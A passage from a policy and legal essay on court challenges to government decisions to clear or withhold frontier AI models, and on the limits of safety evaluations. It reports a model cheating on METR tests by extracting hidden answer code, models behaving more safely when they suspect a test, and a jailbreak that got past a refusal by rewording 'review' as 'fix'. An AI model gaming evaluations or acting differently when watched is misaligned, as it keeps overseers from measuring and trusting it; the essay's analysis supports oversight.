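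The following year, in a case about warning lights for underinflated tyres, the same court wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. This is hard to show when a danger is unlikely but severe. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model created a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would kill 1,000 Americans. Most officials would take that very seriously, but each American's average added risk of death would be about 1 in 34 million, more than 250 times smaller than the agency's figure in *NRDC*. In practice, people would dispute the 1% figure, because there is no established way to calculate it.

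The hospital manager might do better to rely on the cost of protecting herself now. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers who grew conventional alfalfa challenged the government's decision to allow a genetically engineered variety, because bees could carry its pollen to their fields. The Supreme Court found that the farmers had standing because they would have to test their seed and take other precautions even if their crops were never contaminated.

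A hospital that must hire engineers to find flaws before attackers do has a similar argument. It would have to show that the risk justifies the expense. The farmers succeeded because they could show this by pointing to fields within range of the bees, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had no equivalent for. The hospital would need comparable evidence, such as repeated attacks on similar hospitals and test results showing that the model greatly reduces the skill an attacker needs.

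### Advocacy groups

An advocacy group can sue for its members or for itself. If it sues for its members, at least one of them must have standing, the case must fit the group's purpose, and the court must be able to decide it without the members taking part individually.

In *NRDC*, the judges had inferred from statistics that some members would become ill. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a dispute over timber sales in national forests. Five of the nine justices held that a large group must identify a specific member who will suffer harm, and cannot rely on the likelihood that some member will. An AI safety group with half a million supporters would therefore do better to recruit a single hospital with good records of past attacks than to rely on its size.

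*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) makes it harder for groups to sue on their own behalf. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe the drug. They argued that they might have to treat women with complications, which would take up their time and might violate their consciences.

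The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the doctors lacked standing. It found the predicted harms too speculative, partly because federal law already protects doctors from having to perform abortions against their consciences. It also worried that if treating more patients were enough to give them standing, doctors could challenge nearly any government decision to relax a safety rule. A cybersecurity consultant who expects more emergency calls after a model's release would face the same objection.

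The associations had spent money on their own studies and on informing the public about the drug's risks. The Court held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by using its resources to oppose a government policy. It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, saying that people with such objections can take them to Congress and the executive. Under this reasoning, nobody may have standing to challenge a dangerous clearance until it has hurt someone.

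Advocacy groups are better placed to sue for information. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records and go to court if it refuses, without showing that the refusal caused any further harm. The agency can still withhold exempt records, such as classified material.

### What Congress can change

Congress can make it easier for outsiders to sue, but it cannot remove the requirement that they show an injury. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a person living next to the site of a proposed dam. If officials license the dam without an environmental study required by statute, the neighbour can sue without proving that the study would have changed the decision. Similarly, if Congress required a published safety evaluation before a model's release, somebody with a concrete interest could sue over a missing evaluation without proving that the model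 would have failed.

Congress can also specify who may go to court. The Tobacco Control Act lets "any person adversely affected" challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a new tobacco product. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the agency's argument that only the manufacturer could sue, and allowed shops that wanted to sell the company's e-cigarettes to challenge the refusal too. Under a similarly worded AI licensing law, a company like Legion would have a strong claim to sue over a refusal even if the developer did not.

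Nuclear licensing lets outsiders intervene even earlier. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must, on request, grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" and admit that person as a party. The commission generally presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a power reactor have a sufficient interest.

A neighbour must also submit at least one objection that meets the commission's standards. She has to state a specific issue of law or fact, explain the basis for it, and support it with facts or expert opinion. The issue must be within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the commission has to make. She must also show a genuine dispute with the applicant, normally by citing the parts of the application she thinks are wrong. For example, a claim that page 40 underestimates the flood risk might succeed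 if she attached a hydrologist's report, but a general claim that reactors are dangerous would fail.

Outsiders who fail this test can also lose the chance to challenge the decision in court, as *NRC v. Texas* (2025) shows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state had submitted comments opposing the plan. Fasken, a local landowner, had tried to join the proceeding, but the commission rejected Fasken's objections. Both then asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn the licence, and it did.

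The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three. The law on reviewing the commission's licensing orders allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue, and neither Texas nor Fasken had become a party. Submitting comments did not make them parties. Fasken could ask a court to review the commission's refusal to admit it as a party, and had done so without success, but it could not use that refusal to challenge the licence itself. The justices did not decide whether the commission had the power to license the site.

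An agency can also refuse competitors a hearing. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to give one to Envirocare, a waste-disposal company that objected to licences for its rivals. The court held that the commission had reasonably read the Atomic Energy Act as protecting public health and safety, not a company's market share.

If Congress copied this system for AI, it would have to decide whose interests a model affects. A 50-mile rule like the one for reactors would make no sense, because a model can harm someone on another continent. Congress could instead name groups with standing, such as hospitals, utilities and paying customers. It would also need to give them enough of the test results to write a specific objection, since outsiders cannot identify mistakes in an evaluation that officials refuse to release.

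## Can anyone challenge a decision to let a model be released?

Suppose government testers find before a model's release that it is good at a certain kind of attack, but officials do nothing, and criminals then use the model to attack a hospital in that way. Even if the hospital can show standing, it would be challenging the government's failure to act, which American judges are much less willing to review than an order like Lutnick's.

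A hospital's chances of successfully challenging a decision to let a model be released depend mostly on whether a law required officials to act. No such law governs today's voluntary testing. Congress could require officials to publish a finding on each model, and it could provide that a model counts as cleared if they miss a deadline.

### A voluntary test followed by silence

The hospital's main obstacle would be the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop those states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved them as safe and effective for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

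The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether it would win a case and whether its staff have more urgent work, and that it knows more about both than a judge does. The Court also said that a refusal to act usually doesn't coerce anyone, and that when an agency does act, the action gives a court something to examine.

Congress can overcome the presumption against review by telling an agency when to enforce. Under the statute in an earlier case, *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Labor Secretary "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause, so the courts could review his refusal to sue. In *Chaney* the Supreme Court also left room for review if an agency refuses to act only because it believes it lacks the power, if it adopts a policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities, or if it violates the Constitution. Justice Brennan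 added two more situations, a refusal to enforce a regulation still in effect and a decision bought with a bribe.

These exceptions would probably not help the hospital. CAISI has no power to block a release, so it has nothing to enforce. The Commerce Department could send an is-informed letter, but the regulation doesn't require it to, and Congress exempted export controls from APA review. It would be hard to show that the government abdicated a responsibility when no statute gave it one, and the Constitution rarely requires the government to protect people from private criminals.

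Even if the administration's unpublished testing framework contains a promise to act on alarming results, that promise might not be enough to support a challenge. The prisoners in *Chaney* relied on a policy statement in which the FDA called itself "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court found the wording vague and noted that the agency had attached it to a rule it never adopted.

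The hospital could instead use the part of the APA that lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In the Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. Congress had told the bureau not to impair the land's suitability as wilderness. The justices unanimously ruled that this duty was too general, because a judge can compel only a discrete act that the law requires. They added that the act must also be legally required for a claim of unreasonable delay. The hospital can't name such an act, because no law requires officials to publish a score or even to finish a test.

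People who ask an agency for a general rule have a slightly better chance of getting a court to review a refusal. Private groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a majority of the Supreme Court held that judges can review such refusals because they are less frequent than decisions not to enforce, more often depend on legal questions, and come with a public explanation. The EPA had argued, among other things, that voluntary programmes already dealt with the problem. The Court rejected this argument because, under the Clean Air Act, the decision depended on whether the gases endanger health or welfare.

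An administration that preferred voluntary AI testing would presumably give the same reason as the EPA, but a challenger would have no equivalent of the Clean Air Act to rely on. The exemption for export controls also removes the usual right to petition for a rule. Even under the Clean Air Act, court review of a refusal to regulate is "extremely limited". In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States*, the judges found that the EPA's later refusal to start regulating coal mines as sources of air pollution "easily passes muster", although the agency had not decided whether it ought to regulate them.

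### A duty to issue a finding

Suppose Congress passed a law saying that the Commerce Secretary "shall, within 60 days of receiving a covered model, publish a finding on whether its release would create an unacceptable risk". A court could order the Secretary to publish a finding, because the law requires a discrete act by a set date, but it could not tell him what to find. The Supreme Court gave a similar example, a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. A judge could have ordered the FCC to write the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content.

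If Congress left out the 60 days, the hospital would have to show that the delay was unreasonable. Courts generally use the test from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. They consider how fast Congress expected the agency to move, whether the delay threatens health or only money, what other work the agency would have to put off, and how badly the delay hurts people. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. If the model is dangerous, the threat to health would help the hospital's case, but officials with a queue of other models to test would have a good argument that acting faster on this one would delay the rest.

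A challenge is unlikely to bring a quick decision. In *TRAC*, consumer groups wanted the FCC to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds, and the commission had done nothing for almost five years after receiving comments. The court issued no order because the FCC promised to decide by certain dates, but it kept jurisdiction in case the FCC missed them. The D.C. Circuit (2008) considered a telephone company's second petition for an order against the FCC six years after telling the commission to justify its rules. In *In re International Chemical Workers Union*, six years had passed since a union asked for an emergency limit on workers' exposure to cadmium, which can cause lung cancer.

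Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the *TRAC* factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and want courts to give more structured attention to deadlines set by Congress. Their criticism applies especially to frontier models, which can be obsolete within a year. An order that takes six years to win would come too late to be useful.

The hospital could probably challenge a published finding as wrong if the finding determines whether the developer may lawfully release the model, since that is a legal consequence. In *Chaney* the Supreme Court distinguished a refusal to enforce from "an affirmative act of approval" under clear guidelines, such as the Transportation Secretary's approval of a highway through a Memphis park, which the Court had reviewed in 1971. If the finding only informs the public, a court could order officials to publish it but probably would not go further.

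Congress could also require an agency to act if it makes a certain finding, without requiring it to decide whether to make that finding. The law on animal drugs requires the FDA to withdraw its approval of a drug if it finds, after offering a hearing, that the drug has not been shown to be safe. In 1977 the agency proposed to withdraw approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed because they might breed resistant bacteria. It never held the hearings, and decades later it chose to rely on voluntary changes by the industry. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* (2014), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld that choice. An AI law under which officials "shall" block any model they find dangerous would have the same gap unless it also required them to decide whether each model is dangerous.

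*Massachusetts v. EPA* limits this kind of avoidance a little. The Supreme Court said that the EPA could not refuse to decide merely because some uncertainty remained. If the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment, the agency had to say so. Officials who evaluate AI models could often truthfully say that their uncertainty is this profound, so the law would need to specify what happens to a model when they do.

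### Clearance by a missed deadline

Electricity law offers the closest precedent for deemed clearance, and it initially went against challengers. Under the Federal Power Act, a utility's new rates normally take effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) intervenes. In 2014 the operator of New England's grid held an auction for future generating capacity, and the region's annual capacity cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. FERC had only four commissioners at the time. Two wanted to examine the rates for signs of market manipulation and two would have approved them, so the rates took effect.

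In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), a consumer group and the state of Connecticut challenged rates that took effect after the commission's vote tied. The D.C. Circuit held that it had nothing to review, because a tied commission had not acted, and it found no unlawful failure to act. Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Holds That FERC Deadlock Is Unreviewable Under FPA, APA* (2016) explains that the statute declares unreasonable rates unlawful but did not require the commission to set the disputed rates for a hearing or stop them from taking effect. The challengers could still file a complaint about rates already in force, but then they would carry the burden of proof.

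If Congress copied that wording for AI, the hospital would have nothing to challenge in court. *Norton* and *TRAC* help only while an agency still has a duty to perform, and here the duty would end at the deadline. If officials later declined to pull the model from the market, *Chaney* would protect that decision. If they denied a petition for a stricter general rule, courts would give the denial only the weak review that the EPA's critics got. The Commerce Department also has one head rather than several commissioners, so it could clear a model by not answering, and outsiders would not learn whether officials were satisfied or had run out of time.

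A statute's wording can make approval by inaction open to challenge. Under federal law, a casino agreement between a state and a tribe is deemed approved if the Interior Secretary doesn't act on it within 45 days, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the statute. In *Amador County v. Salazar* (2011), the D.C. Circuit read those words as requiring the Secretary to reject unlawful agreements, so a county could challenge his failure to act.

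Congress also amended the Federal Power Act in 2018 to treat a deadlock over rates as an order that courts can review, and to require each commissioner to explain his or her view in writing. The judges in *Public Citizen* had attributed any unfairness to the statute's text and invited lawmakers to change it, according to Akin Gump's *House Passes Fair RATES Act to Provide for Rehearing*. When FERC later tied again over a new electricity market in the Southeast, clean-energy groups sued and won in part at the D.C. Circuit in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023).

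They first had to dispute whether they had filed on time. FERC rejected their requests for rehearing as late because it calculated that its time to decide had run out on October 11, 2021, though it did not announce the result until October 13. When an agency decides by failing to act, the decision has no obvious date, so a statute has to set one.

### Which way does review push officials?

A developer whose model is withheld by government order can point to lost sales and the order itself, while people exposed to a cleared model usually have neither a provable injury nor an order to challenge. *Chaney* makes this difference part of the law, since two of its reasons for not reviewing agency inaction are that inaction coerces nobody and gives a court no specific action to review. Both reasons reflect the regulated company's perspective. In *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*,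 Sunstein (1985) argued that courts have several legitimate grounds for reviewing an agency's failure to enforce or regulate.

Officials who expect lawsuits mostly from one side will tend to protect themselves against that side. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. The EPA did not complete another ban under that provision until 2019. The court was not the only cause of the delay, because Congress had written a demanding test. The same law also gave opponents of asbestos a right that the hospital lacks, since it let anyone petition the EPA for such a rule and sue if the agency refused or did not answer within 90 days.

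Many economists think that agencies are too cautious about approval. If an approved drug harms people, newspapers print the victims' photographs and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die waiting for a useful drug rarely know that it existed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman concluded that the stricter drug law of 1962 had greatly reduced the number of new medicines and cost patients more than it saved them. On this view, some legal pressure towards approval is a useful correction.

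Deadlines can evidently push officials towards clearance even if nobody sues. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. After the FDA disputed their data, they revised the figures but kept the conclusion.

The argument about over-cautious agencies fits AI less well than medicine. When Fable went offline, its users noticed within hours and a customer sued within two weeks, so the victims of withholding were easier to see than those of a bad clearance usually are. But officials can also delay an unreleased model that the public has never heard of, and then the argument applies because the people harmed by the delay are hard to see. It would also apply if investigators traced a disastrous attack to a model that officials had cleared, because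 the victims of clearance would then be easy to see.

The threat of a lawsuit currently puts little pressure on governments to allow a release, because developers have little chance of getting a court to review an export order or an informal request. The pressure would be much greater under a licensing law that let developers appeal refusals but gave nobody else a way to challenge approvals.

### Words that would open a clearance to review

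Congress could reduce this imbalance with fairly ordinary drafting. The law would need to say that officials "shall determine" by a fixed date whether a model meets a stated standard, not just that they "may review" it. Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016. Under the original 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA let the review period pass without acting. Now the company must wait until the agency makes a determination.

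The law would also have to require a written finding with reasons, for clearances as well as refusals. If Congress wanted a missed deadline to count as clearance, it could treat the lapse as a final order made on the last day of the period and require the responsible official to explain it. If the official said only that the testers were busy, a judge would probably send the explanation back as inadequate, so the statute should say whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

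People affected by a release would need a right to petition for reconsideration. This would be useful even without a lawsuit, because reconsideration could take in new evidence, such as a jailbreak discovered a week after release, whereas a court mostly looks at the evidence officials had when they decided. Officials would also need a deadline for deciding the petition. Under a natural-gas statute, in the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an application for rehearing fails automatically if FERC does not act on it within 30 days, and this silence counts as final agency action.

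Agencies can get around a loosely worded time limit. Under a different gas statute, FERC used to respond to applications by giving itself more time to consider them, which kept challengers out of court. The D.C. Circuit ended the practice in 2020, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Ends FERC Practice of Delaying Judicial Review Through Tolling Orders* (2020).

According to the official text on govinfo, the first gas statute generally bars a court from considering an objection that the challenger left out of the application for rehearing, unless the challenger had a reasonable ground for omitting it. That is reasonable for a pipeline company that has seen the whole file, but a hospital that has never seen the test results would need a more generous rule, or a 30-day deadline that starts only when officials publish those results. A petition should not suspend a release automatically,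 because a competitor could then keep a rival's model off the market just by filing one.

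## What can a safety evaluation prove?

Suppose a court agrees to review a decision to withhold or clear a model, and the official's main evidence is a test report. The opposing lawyer may represent a developer who says the model was safe enough or a hospital that says it was not. In either case, she will challenge the report by asking what the testers measured and whether the official's conclusion goes beyond what they measured.

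An official who withholds a model usually needs to establish that it has a dangerous capability, that customers can use that capability despite the product's safeguards, and that harm will follow. A test in which a model attacks a simulated network is direct evidence of capability, but it is much weaker evidence of what customers can do, and weaker still of harm. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for CAISI, the US government's own testing body, says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured" and treats how well tests before release predict risk afterwards as an open question. A lawyer challenging the official's decision would probably cite both points.

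### Ten attacks on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which a model can take over by completing 32 steps. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

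Three completions prove that the model can do this under test conditions, since a model would not complete 32 steps by luck. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

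Statistics matter more when an official relies on the success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. If the official told a judge that the model succeeds about a third of the time, the other side could reply that the true rate might be one in fourteen or nearly two in three.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 26% to 88%. An official who had cleared the April version, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, might want to withhold the newer one because its success rate had doubled. But if the two versions were equally capable, their 9 successes would be randomly distributed among the 20 attempts, and would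 split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

The institute was probably right that the newer version was stronger, because it also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. But an official who had only the two counts from "The Last Ones" could not have proved it.

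### When a model fails the test

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate still reaches about 31%. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but a criminal who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. An official who clears a model because it scored zero needs to know how many attempts the testers made.

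Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model has. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". Its success depends partly on money, because a model often does better when it can produce more text, which costs more. On its shorter cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the institute says it understates what they can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

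A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network. The institute warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who knew only that the model had failed could have cleared it on the unsupported assumption that it was bad at such attacks.

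Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and provides a checklist for designing better ones. It warns that a weak link between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported policies.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a research non-profit, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got very different results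 depending on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so the highest figure is extrapolated far beyond anything METR measured. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

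Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under either of the others, for the same behaviour. The usual rule makes sense if legislators care about how much honest programming a model can do. If they are worried about hacking, a model that breaks into a hidden answer file has arguably shown the skill they fear. Legislators would need to set the scoring rule along with the threshold; otherwise, officials could choose the rule after seeing the results.

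METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores. That judgment seems sensible, but OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

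### What can a customer do with it?

OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed. Testing the railfree version measures raw ability, as does testing the versions that developers give CAISI. A test of Mythos 5 would also have measured raw ability, so an official would have learned very little from it about what Fable's customers could do.

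To find that out, testers have to attack the safeguards. Before Fable's launch, they had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence, but like ten failed attempts at a network, it shows only that these testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Anthropic's later claim that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases needs similar care. An opponent would ask how many attempts the figure was based on and whether testers had varied the wording. If one attempt in a hundred got through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic can reasonably reply that even the rare successes lack enough detail to help an attacker, but its case then depends on the content of the model's answers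 as well as the percentage.

Government testers have little shared guidance on any of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice from a group of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. It mostly covers automated tests of capability and leaves out safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, the two things officials and Anthropic disagreed about in June.

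### Models that notice the test

Frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026, *EvalDetectBench*). If a model refuses a dangerous request because it recognises a test, the result overstates how safe the model will be in ordinary use.

*SayDo* (2026) measured this in models that control simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, since a model might be more suspicious of obviously dangerous tasks that it would refuse anyway. Suspicion also did not always make models safer. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, but then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid and did so.

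An experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo gives better evidence of cause and effect. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as direct evidence that awareness of a test changes the safety results.

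This research would help a hospital challenging a clearance more than a developer challenging a withholding decision, because the usual worry is that models behave better when observed. But the hospital would need to show that the research applied to the model in question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments across 37 open models and concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. Officials would also have trouble proving that a model had not noticed it was being tested. In the robot tests, the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion.

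### Could other models do the same?

Withdrawing a model that can give dangerous answers may protect nobody if other products give the same answers. This was the central dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said that other models could reproduce the Amazon findings, and dozens of security experts made a similar point in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The experts rejected what they described as the government's justification, that Fable gave users a unique "uplift", meaning ability beyond what other AI models provide.

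Moussouris, the outside reviewer who read the Amazon report, found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk, according to Fortune (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Her review therefore gives some support to the government's claim that users could get past a refusal, but very little to the claim that harm would follow.

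The British tests show how hard it is to compare models. GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale by June, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the two as similar in ability. With ten attempts each, equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability, just as scores of 3 and 6 are weak evidence of a difference. Epoch AI, a research group, later explained that some people who considered the models equal had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, while others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests then showed a large gap in their ability to develop exploits. Anthropic's comparison over the Amazon report may also have used too easy a task, since even its small Haiku 4.5 model could do it.

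Whether other tools can do the same also depends on the date. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available at the time, and a jailbreak that provides no additional help gets the lowest rating. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw.

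This is a sensible way to judge what a single decision would change. But if officials wrongly cleared one dangerous model, its presence on the market would become an argument for clearing the next, so a government might reasonably consider several models together.

A model can provide uplift without causing harm. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that there is "a huge delta" between understanding a vulnerability and using it to achieve an objective. Researchers can partly address this uncertainty by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Such studies can show whether the model helps, but not whether criminals will use it.

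### Would another laboratory get the same result?

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, often perform differently when testers repeat the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculated that testers typically need about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2% improvement and 36 for a 1% improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compared coding agents over three runs each, the weaker combination of agent and model would have scored higher in 28 to 44% of possible draws. These papers mostly concern small differences, and large ones need far fewer runs. But each run in such studies usually produces an average score, while an attack on "The Last Ones" either finishes or does not, so confirming even a large difference in completion rates takes many attempts.

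Outsiders often cannot repeat a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the British institute published its own results. Yet key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, many capability tests relied on internal methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of only 25% for third-party replication, because the developer promised outside testing only when it saw a need.

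A judge should not expect a safety evaluation to meet the kind of settled professional standard she might expect of a blood test, because researchers are still developing standards. CAISI published draft guidance for comment in early 2026 and acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) proposed statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how difficult each question is.

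### A record that an outsider can check

Two proposals for standard reports, *EvalCards* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), aim to give readers enough information to repeat a test and interpret its result. *Evaluation Cards* also shows readers which information is missing. For a government decision about a model's release, the record should contain at least the following:

1. **Model version.** Testers should identify the exact checkpoint and the date of the test. The developer should keep a copy for as long as anyone can challenge the decision.

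2. **Safeguards.** The record should list the filters, refusals and access limits in force during each test, and give separate results for tests without them.

3. **Prompts.** Testers need to keep the exact wording, the tools they gave the model and the token limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they also document each change they make to improve results, with the reason for it. In the Fable case, an outsider would have needed to see both the request to "review" the code, which the model refused, and the request to "fix" it.

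4. **Number of runs.** This includes failed and discarded attempts, and for safeguard tests it also includes the techniques that did not work. Otherwise, officials could report the one success in a thousand attempts, or a developer could report only the failures.

5. **Scoring rule.** Testers should write this down before they begin and keep the transcripts, so that someone else can apply a different rule, as METR did. If software grades the answers, people should check a sample.

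6. **Baseline.** The record should show how other available models, existing tools or human experts performed on the same tasks, under the same conditions and on what date.

By this standard, the public evidence from June is poor. Lutnick's letter named the two models but gave no test results. Anthropic named the models it had compared with Fable, but its announcement of the two models' return did not include the prompts or the number of attempts. The British institute's posts on Mythos Preview are much better on runs, token limits and comparisons with other models, but they do not specify which safeguards were active.

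Testers cannot always publish everything on this list. A working jailbreak prompt would help attackers, and developers could train future models on published test questions, which would inflate those models' scores. But most of the rest can be public without much risk. For example, the British institute reported that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. That figure is of no use to a criminal, and readers can use it to work out how uncertain the result is.

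## What standard of evidence could the law set?

An official may have a complete test record, showing that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and that testers failed to get past its safeguards, and still not know whether the law lets her withhold the model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can say how safe a technology must be until society has decided how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits, and that governments have largely skipped this discussion for AI.

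### Four separate choices

Disputes about whether the evidence against a model was strong enough are often about four different things: the standard of proof, the burden of proof, the standard of review in court, and the level of risk, meaning how likely and how serious a harm must be before officials may act.

Legislators can set the risk threshold, the standard of proof, and the standard of judicial review independently. For example, they could let officials withhold any model with at least a 2% chance of causing a major cyberattack, require officials to show that the model more likely than not meets that threshold, and tell judges to overturn only unreasonable findings.

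Lawyers on both sides gain from confusing the level of risk with the standard of proof. The law in this example does not require the government to show that an attack will probably happen, but a developer's lawyer might imply that it does. If the testers misread their logs, the reading is just as wrong when the attack they feared is severe, but a government lawyer might argue that the severity makes thin evidence enough.

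### A rule for the level of risk

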